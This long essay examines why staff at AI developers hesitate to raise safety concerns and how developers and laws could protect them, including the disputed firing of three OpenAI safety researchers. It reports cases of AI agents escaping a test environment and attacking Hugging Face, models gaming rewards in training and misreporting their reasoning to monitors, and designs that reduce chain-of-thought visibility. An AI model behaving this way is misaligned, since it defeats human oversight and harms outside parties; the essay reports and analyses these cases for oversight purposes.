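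The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen when engineers and managers follow such rules. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers could not tell how bad the damage was, so they made three requests for images of the shuttle in orbit. Managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

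The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. When foam struck Columbia's wing, managers wanted engineers to show that the wing was unsafe before seeking images of it, but the engineers needed the images to show this. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had requested images, drafted a strongly worded email calling the refusal wrong but did not send it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter and was deferring to management's judgement.

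Rocha noticed the danger, judged it serious and told people about it, but he did not take it further up the hierarchy. Images might not have saved the crew, since any rescue would have been difficult, but nobody could attempt one without them.

An evaluator at an AI developer can face the same trap. She may suspect that a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, and need two more weeks of tests to find out. If her manager won't delay the release without proof of danger, she can't finish the tests that might provide it before the model is released. He could avoid this by requiring the people who want to release the model to provide evidence that it is safe.

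### Deadlines and the race with rivals

Concerns become harder to raise as a deadline approaches. An engineer who questions a test six weeks before a launch is asking for some extra work, but the same question on the evening before could waste months of planning by other teams. By then she also has less time to check whether she is right, so she is more likely to be wrong in front of people who are already tired. Accepting a promise to fix the problem later becomes tempting.

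Haste can also prevent people from recognising an emergency. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a short talk, and on the way each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Students who believed they were late were less likely to help him. The researchers thought some of them hadn't stopped to interpret what they saw. An engineer skimming a log before a launch may likewise overlook a result that would have worried her on a quieter day, and not realise she had anything to report.

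At an AI developer, successive releases and new rivals may leave staff no time to return to what they postponed, as staff in most industries can once a deadline passes. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", Reuters reported.

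Written safety promises can protect staff from this pressure, because an employee who asks for a delay can say she is only applying the company's own rule. Axios reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. Whatever the merits of that change, staff can now invoke the rule in fewer cases, and an engineer whose concern falls outside it has to rely on her own standing in the company.

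### Allegations about OpenAI and Anthropic

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the attack was predictable because OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping.

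The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), but NPR gives no example. OpenAI's quoted replies do not address this accusation. Its spokesman said the state seemed to be picking on OpenAI for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He also said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and he denied that it had stonewalled the attorney general (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

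Bonta's complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging* notes that the company itself reported these cases and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number gives some indication of how hard the agents are to control, but it is not evidence that staff hid the incidents, because someone at OpenAI must have recorded them. No court has ruled on any of the complaint's claims.

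NPR reports that OpenAI also acknowledged after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If those researchers had asked for the monitoring beforehand, leaders failed to act on a concern, but if they reached that view only afterwards, the failure was one of not noticing the need. The lawsuit could help show which happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the process might produce a fuller account of what happened, although a settlement before trial could prevent that.

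A week later, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) summarises the story, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that more capable models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that some misreported their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

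Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared that they would put profit first. This resembles the belief that speaking up is futile, which Morrison and Milliken described. But the sources described ongoing internal debates, so many of their colleagues were evidently speaking up. The story is good evidence that some employees are alarmed, but weak evidence of how many, because it relies on two dozen people from two large companies who chose to talk to a journalist.

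Anthropic and OpenAI both told Axios that they act on such concerns. Anthropic said it can slow down or hold back a model even when that hurts the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow releases. It had already held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, and had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after another system gained limited access to the internet. These delays count against the view that speaking up achieves nothing, but they don't show whether staff concerns prompted them. Employees who see a pause follow a public incident may conclude that only incidents change anything.

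### Assuming that someone else will speak

When several people see the same danger, each may leave it to the others. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students heard, over an intercom, what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Those who believed they alone could hear him got help much more often, and faster, than those who thought others were listening too.

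The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985. Suppose that N people see a problem. Each gains b if at least one of them reports it, and anyone who reports it loses c, which is smaller than b. A lone witness will report it, because the gain exceeds the loss. When there are more witnesses, each would prefer that someone else report it.

If all the witnesses behave alike, each is equally well off speaking or staying silent at the balance point. A witness who speaks loses c, while one who stays silent loses the benefit b only if none of the other N − 1 people speaks. If q is the chance that any one person stays silent, then c = b × q^(N−1). The table shows the result when c is a quarter of b, a ratio chosen for illustration.

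| Witnesses | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that at least one speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 94% |
| 5 | 29% | 82% |
| 10 | 14% | 79% |

In this model, adding witnesses makes it less likely that anyone reports the danger. Real colleagues can do better by talking to each other, and many people feel a duty to speak whatever the others do. Still, by the same logic, a test log open to 200 employees can be less safe than one that a single named person must read and sign.

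People also look to each other to judge whether something is an emergency. If ten engineers see a worrying result and each hides her worry until she knows what the others think, each will see nine colleagues who seem calm. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

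Coxon had heard what leaders said in private, so their softer public language had not misled him. It is more likely to mislead new staff and people in other departments, who may know their leaders' views mainly from interviews. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct. A senior employee who does this and keeps his job can show colleagues better than a departing employee can that their worry is neither odd nor forbidden.

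### Loyalty to a mission that requires winning

Some employees keep quiet because they believe that raising a concern could cause a delay that would help less careful rivals. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about competition between countries. He said that American developers could not pause because the Chinese would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

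Even if beating rivals matters as much as an employee believes, which is open to dispute, that is a poor reason to stay silent about a fault. Reporting the fault gives the leaders information, and they still decide whether to delay. If winning matters that much, they need to know what risks they would be taking to win. By staying silent, she makes the decision for them, usually with less knowledge of the rivals' progress than they have. The fault may also take only a day to fix.

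Competition with rivals is sometimes a reason to speak up. Aschenbrenner's memo used rivalry with China as the reason to improve security, since a company that lets a rival copy its work loses its lead. A model that acts against its developer's instructions would also be of little use in a race. An employee who worries about seeming disloyal can often present a concern as something the mission needs.

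The approach works well for dangers that threaten the company's lead but poorly for dangers to outsiders, such as a risk to users that would never slow development. If staff learn that leaders listen only to arguments about winning, they may stop raising concerns about harm to outsiders.

### Speaking in numbers

An open letter can ease several of these pressures at once. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed one called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Infobae, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for regulating the pace of AI, but did not ask for a slowdown now. A report carried by KEYT describes the request more strongly, as a call for regulation to slow the pace of AI.

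Signing with more than a thousand others carries less risk than objecting alone, because a company can't easily punish so many people and each signer can see that the worry is widespread. The risk was lower still at Anthropic, where the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed too, and both names probably helped others to sign. Because such senior people signed, an employee's signature is weak evidence of whether they would contradict their boss.

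The number of signatures may also depend on a few people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose one of 100 employees will sign a letter whatever the others do, another will sign once one person has signed, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up signing. But if the employee who was waiting for one signature waits for two instead, the first person signs and nobody follows, although the other 99 employees are as willing as before.

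A near-empty list of signatures is weak evidence that staff are content, because people may be reluctant to be the first to sign in public. Organisers can reduce this problem by collecting names privately and publishing them only after an agreed number have signed.

Joint letters suit general concerns better than specific ones. Hundreds of people can agree that governments should be able to control the pace of AI, but perhaps only three know that a certain test ran with the wrong settings. Those three may not be free to tell the others, so they still have to raise the problem themselves.

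### Why shared pressure matters so much

Suppose five employees notice a danger and each independently has a 30% chance of speaking up. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one speaks up is about 83%.

Now suppose that in half of the company's teams, each person has only a 5% chance of speaking up because of a harsh manager or a constant rush. In the other half, the chance is 55%. The company-wide average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of five witnesses speaks up is only 23% in the first group, compared with 98% in the second. Across the whole company, that chance falls from 83% to about 60%.

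More witnesses only partly repair this. Going from five witnesses to ten raises the company-wide chance that someone speaks up from 60% to only about 70%, because the extra five people in a silenced team are under the same pressure as the first five. It works much better to raise each person's chance of speaking in the silenced teams. Raising it from 5% to 20% returns the company-wide chance with five witnesses to about 83%. The same 15-point increase in the open teams, from 55% to 70%, would bring the company-wide chance to only 61%, since somebody in those teams almost always speaks already.

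## How a developer receives a concern and treats the person who raised it

A developer that wants to hear safety concerns needs a procedure that doesn't depend on one sympathetic manager. Someone outside the management chain involved should investigate each concern, and the person who raised it should get a written answer with reasons and a way to appeal to the board. The developer must treat that person fairly afterwards, even if it later suspects them of breaking its confidentiality rules. Whistleblower law in California and the European Union protects some reports to regulators and inside the company, but rarely protects private conversations with outside experts. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 in a dispute that involved such conversations.

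### A procedure borrowed from nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets its staff file a *differing professional opinion* when they think the agency has made a wrong decision on a technical, legal or policy matter. Staff don't have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule, which makes the programme a useful model for AI developers, where the most serious dangers may arise even when everyone follows the rules.

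The employee normally talks to her supervisor first. If that doesn't settle the matter, she fills in a form that asks for the agency's position, her own position and what could happen if the agency is wrong. She sends it to a programme manager outside her own chain of command. Having to state the other side's view filters out some complaints that rest on a misunderstanding. But a developer that copied this step exactly would miss concerns from people who are still unsure or afraid of their supervisor, so it should also accept two rough sentences or an anonymous note.

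The programme manager then confirms that the opinion has arrived and qualifies for review. At an AI developer, the acknowledgement should name the person handling the concern, give a date for the answer and state whether the disputed work will go ahead in the meantime. Otherwise an evaluator who reports a flawed test may find out days later that customers are already using the model.

The NRC chooses a panel of three people who had no part in the disputed decision to review the opinion, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. An independent panel is harder to assemble at an AI developer, where most people who understand a model may have helped build it and may own shares whose value depends on its release. One seat could go to an outside expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The human resources department can investigate a complaint about how a manager reacted,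 but it can't judge whether a test result is misleading.

The NRC panel reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision and explains it to the employee. This is a weakness in the model because that manager may run the office whose decision the employee disputes. A developer could instead give the decision to an executive with no stake in the release.

The developer's answer has to address the evidence. If an evaluator reports that her biological weapons test ran with an extra filter, "We take safety very seriously and have reviewed your feedback" gives her nothing to assess. A proper answer would be, "We repeated the test without the filter. The model stayed under our limit on all three measures, and the results are attached. If you find a fourth measure that matters, we will reopen this." She can check that answer, and if she keeps objecting without new evidence, her manager can fairly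 tell her that the matter is settled.

An NRC employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official. At a developer, the equivalent is the board of directors or a committee of its independent members. An appeal against a release is useless if the release happens first, but automatically delaying the release for every appeal would give every employee a veto. One compromise is to hold the release for a few days when the investigator finds that the concern has substance and the harm would be hard to undo.

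The last step is to check how the employee is treated afterwards. Retaliation is often less visible than dismissal, and may take the form of a poor rating or exclusion from planning meetings. Someone outside her management chain should compare her pay, ratings and assignments with those of similar colleagues, and ask her directly how people have treated her. A developer will have too few cases for statistics to show much, so this person needs to read each file.

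The following deadlines are suggestions for an AI developer, and no law requires them.

| Step | Ordinary concern | Concern about an imminent release |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Two working days | Same day |
| Naming an investigator | One week | Next day |
| Written answer | 30 days | Before the release |
| Decision on an appeal | 30 days | Three days, with the release on hold |
| Checks for retaliation | After 6, 12 and 24 months | After 6, 12 and 24 months |

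The NRC itself is much slower. Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing opinion in 2013. He argued that nearby faults, including one discovered in 2008, could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. A panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed. The public could later read both sides' arguments, which is a reasonable outcome for someone who loses. But an AI developer may release several models in the time this process took.

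Using the programme can also be unpleasant. In 2018, the NRC published an internal study of reprisal and its chilling effect on staff who raise differing views. Some of these staff believed that managers had punished them for doing so. Even with good rules for hearing concerns, a developer therefore still needs to check on people after they raise one.

### What reporting systems achieve, and how often people suffer

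In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more went on to face fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and to pay less in them. They used records from a firm that runs these systems for many American companies. Their findings may reassure managers who worry that an easy procedure will bring many complaints and make the company look badly run.

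The study can't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Well-managed companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The reports also covered ordinary workplace problems such as harassment and theft, so the result may not apply to reports about technical dangers. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news, and not to reward managers for receiving none.

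The best-known figures on reprisal come from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, the federal agency that ran the 2010 survey of government employees on who reports wrongdoing. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) found that about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had then experienced reprisal, threats of it, or both. That proportion was about the same as in 1992, even though Congress strengthened the protections for federal whistleblowers in 1994. It may have stayed the same partly because courts later interpreted those protections narrowly.

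These are employees' own perceptions, and some may have blamed a report for a poor rating they would have received anyway. But colleagues react to what they hear, whether or not it is accurate. If a third of known reporters feel punished, and the cases are independent, an employee who knows three reporters has about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)^3) of knowing at least one who felt punished. The one-third figure covers only people who thought others knew they had reported a concern, so a developer can reduce the danger by limiting who learns the reporter's name.

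### From the "Right to Warn" letter to published policies

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

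OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. The policy lists whom staff can approach, offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms their right to report to government agencies. In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, campaigned for the other developers to publish theirs. That summer, the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI had published its full policy.

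Anthropic planned to publish a policy of its own in December 2025. It had already promised some protections in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous models. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the officer in charge of that policy, and reports about the officer's conduct could go to the board. Anthropic also promised to investigate reports and protect the people who made them.

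OpenAI's policy covers many kinds of misconduct, while Anthropic's 2024 promises concerned breaches of one document. Anthropic was more specific about what happens when a report is about the person who receives it. Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but those codes cover topics ranging from bribery to expenses and give an AI evaluator little help with a disputed safety test.

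Publishing a policy on safety concerns lets candidates compare employers before accepting a job, and lets staff quote it to a manager who ignores it. A candidate can check whether the policy covers dangers that break no rule, who investigates, and whether she would be given reasons and could appeal. Whether a developer follows its ban on retaliation is harder to verify. OpenAI had had such a ban for about two years when it fired the three researchers, and the two sides still disagree about whether the company complied.

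### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a section on whistleblowers at companies that train the largest AI models. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The US has only a bill at the federal level. The table shows whom each would protect.

| Law | People covered | What they can report | To whom |
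|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants and some others | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones | The company or a public authority, and the public under strict conditions |
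| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, and failure to deal with a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or their managers |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving a powerful model. The law would probably protect the evaluator who worries about a biological weapons test if she told her manager or the attorney general. An engineer on a product team who noticed the same flaw might not be covered, because assessing such risks is not her job. The engineer would then have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law.

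SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who reports a danger monthly updates, and bring reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This is much easier to prove if the company wrote down its reasons when it acted.

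The EU directive covers more people and sets stricter deadlines. A company has to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. An employee can go to the public if the authorities fail to act in time or if she has good reason to believe the danger is imminent. A report that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets. However, the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and it is less clear how far an engineer in San Francisco could rely on the directive against an American employer.

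None of this does much to protect an employee who calls an outside safety researcher. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said after the OpenAI dismissals that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He added that the law probably shouldn't protect those (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). There is a good argument for his view, since a company could hardly keep secrets if employees could lawfully share them with any expert they trusted. But a regulator couldn't make sense of some concerns without an expert's opinion. Federal law lets an employee share trade secrets in confidence with a lawyer to report a suspected violation, so a lawyer is usually the safest first call.

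The federal bill would protect more people but has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like SB 53, it would cover some dangers that don't break any law, which answers one of the main complaints in the 2024 letter.

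Another proposal in Congress could weaken existing protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a package of federal AI bills would replace state laws on the safety of the most advanced models, including California's. The draft released in June included its own whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. If Congress overrode state law without passing equivalent protections for whistleblowers, staff in California could have fewer rights than they do now.

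### How OpenAI came to fire three researchers

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Much of their work concerned *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which means reading the notes a model writes to itself while it works through a problem. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read these notes, according to the Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

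Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

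Korbak dealt with outsiders because OpenAI made him the technical contact for METR and Redwood when it let them investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Nolan reports that the two groups got six days in the end.

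On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

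### The two accounts

The three fired researchers each say OpenAI gave them a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had written or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

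Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. The researchers say in their open letter that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, and says she asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes her dismissal harder to explain.

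All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, in their letter published on 8 October, they say their contacts with outsiders took place in discussion with board members and top executives. They ask OpenAI to keep its promises about outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They also warn that the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues.

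OpenAI replied the next day that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes. The company told Huo that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. When the Journal reported on the phone checks later in October, OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed the researchers.

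### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not publicly identified a document or message that any of the three mishandled. It also has not said who leaked the information about Astra, or whether it found out. The company may have good reasons to keep some of this private, such as protecting its secrets or preparing for a lawsuit. Employees' privacy is a weaker reason to withhold the details from the employees themselves, who say they have received nothing in writing.

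Outsiders also can't tell how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The claim that OpenAI used the rule as a pretext would be stronger if many of his colleagues used such messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, while earlier firings of less outspoken employees for similar conduct would support the company's account.

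The fact that all three were outspoken is only weak evidence that they were fired for their opinions. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are outspoken about safety. If the company fired three employees at random, the chance that all three would be outspoken is about one in a thousand. But a leak investigation doesn't choose people at random, and those who press hardest on safety also tend to talk most to outside safety groups. If investigators examined 20 people with such contacts, 15 of them outspoken, and the company fired three of the 20 regardless of their opinions, the chance that all three would be outspoken is about 40%.

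Balesni himself has considered an explanation other than retaliation. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation, made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. That would reassure their former colleagues only slightly more than retaliation would. Korbak told the Journal he was hearing that staff were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear he describes is plausible, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

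### Earlier dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had raised security concerns with the board, and Pavel Izmailov, another safety researcher. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comment. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

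The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which act got him fired. This made OpenAI look worse, because people could judge for themselves whether sharing such a document deserved dismissal, which helps explain why a company might prefer to say less the next time. But other staff at least learned what to avoid, whereas in 2026 they had to guess.

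Not every departure of a safety researcher belongs on a list of alleged reprisals. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. The company had reportedly fired only two of them, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Resignations by researchers who have lost confidence in the leadership are also a bad sign, but they aren't evidence of retaliation.

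In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to the remaining staff. A company also has just as much difficulty proving its innocence to people who can't see the evidence.

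The former xAI engineer who sued in June 2026 says the company fired him for making safety complaints, while the OpenAI researchers' dispute is largely about contact with outsiders. Complaints inside a company are closer to what the law protects. If his case goes to trial, the public may also learn more about it than about the researchers' dispute.

### Enforcing confidentiality without silencing staff

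A developer can't promise never to dismiss someone who has raised a safety concern. Employees who expected to be suspected of leaking could then protect themselves by raising one, and a real leaker could give a rival or a foreign government the design of a dangerous model. But if the developer fires outspoken people without a convincing explanation, their colleagues will assume it fired them for speaking up. So it needs to punish leaks in a way that staff can tell apart from punishing dissent.

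Clear rules about outside contact do the most good, because vague ones mainly deter careful people. Suppose an employee holds shares worth $5 million that she would lose if the company fired her, and she thinks talking to an evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal. The conversation has an expected cost to her of $100,000 and no personal benefit, so she will probably avoid it, even if the company would have been happy for her to talk. Vague rules do little to stop someone who intends to leak, because he has already decided to break the rules.

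In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A good rule would list the approved organisations, off-limits topics and permitted messaging apps, and specify whether staff may use disappearing messages. It would also name someone who can approve exceptions in writing within a day or two. If an employee follows the rule and still reveals something sensitive, the developer should correct them, not punish them. If the developer provides a separate phone or account for these conversations, it will also have less reason to ask for anyone's personal phone.

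Staff also need to know how outside evaluators can use what they tell them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed terms in November with Apollo Research, one of its outside evaluators, that bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This may keep rumours out of the reports, but an employee who expects Apollo to make her warning public should know about the restriction beforehand.

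If the developer concludes that someone has broken a rule, it should give her written reasons before it decides what to do. The reasons should identify the rule, what she did and when, and the evidence. For example, the developer could write, "You sent the 3 August design summary to an outside researcher without approval, which section 4 forbids," without revealing a technical secret. She can then reply that she had approval, or that the version she sent left out the design. Company lawyers may object that written reasons create evidence for a lawsuit, and security staff may not want to reveal how they trace leaks. The developer can withhold how it detected the offence, but if it can't describe the offence, it should question whether the evidence is strong enough to justify dismissing her.

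Someone independent should review a leak case before anyone is dismissed. Suppose that one of 40 people under investigation is a leaker, and that investigators accuse a leaker 90% of the time and an innocent person 5% of the time. On average they would accuse about 0.9 leakers and two innocent people, so roughly two-thirds of those accused would be innocent. If a second reviewer with the same error rates, but making separate mistakes, had to agree, the innocent share would fall to about one in nine. The chance that the leaker escapes would rise from 10% to 19%.

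The reviewer's mistakes will be independent of the investigators' only if she doesn't rely on their summary and doesn't report to the executive who wants the dismissal. An independent board member or an outside lawyer could do the review, with technical help. She should ask whether the company would dismiss an employee who hadn't raised concerns for the same conduct, and look at how it handled similar cases. If nobody else has lost a job for using the wrong messaging app, the company needs a better reason to dismiss this employee.

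A suspected leaker may do more damage while a review is under way, so the developer can suspend her access immediately and keep paying her until the review ends. This protects the secrets without prejudging the case. A suspension can still frighten colleagues, so it should be short. Every dismissal for mishandling information should be reviewed, whether or not the person had raised concerns. Otherwise the company would have to keep a list of people who had, and that list could be used against them.

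After a dismissal, the remaining staff want to know whether they are safe. OpenAI's research leaders told employees that the company does not fire people for raising concerns, but employees had no way to check this. Such an assurance would be more convincing if a named independent director could tell staff that she had read the full file, that the company had treated similar cases the same way, and that they could still talk to the same outside groups under the same rules.

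## How to keep and promote staff who raise concerns

A developer can lose the staff who raise safety concerns even if it never dismisses anyone for speaking up. Some resign because nobody responds to their concerns, and others stay but stop getting promoted. There is fairly good evidence that managers think less of people who challenge them, and some evidence that owning company shares discourages staff from raising concerns publicly. The remedies make sense, but researchers have tested few of them.

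### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Being able to leave makes voice more powerful, because managers pay attention to people they could lose. But those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

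After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees got him reinstated within days by signing a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. They weren't raising a safety concern, and many hoped to take part in a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. A single safety researcher who threatens to resign has much less power, unless her skills are rare or others would follow her.

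Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that pressure on developers works partly because they fear their own staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. If he is right, even a few resignations can worry a company when they change how everyone else sees it.

Unlike a customer who gives up on a bad restaurant, a researcher who resigns from an AI developer is still exposed to whatever the company builds. Hirschman saw that this continued exposure could keep people in an organisation for too long, because the worse the organisation gets, the more harm they expect if they leave.

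### Unanswered concerns and resignation

*When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013) examined this choice in the restaurants of an American chain. More speaking up went with lower turnover where managers were open to change, involved staff in decisions and had the resources to act, but with higher turnover where managers lacked these qualities. The study can't prove that unanswered concerns caused the resignations, and restaurant staff can change jobs more easily than most people. But it gives employers a reason not to invite concerns they can't deal with.

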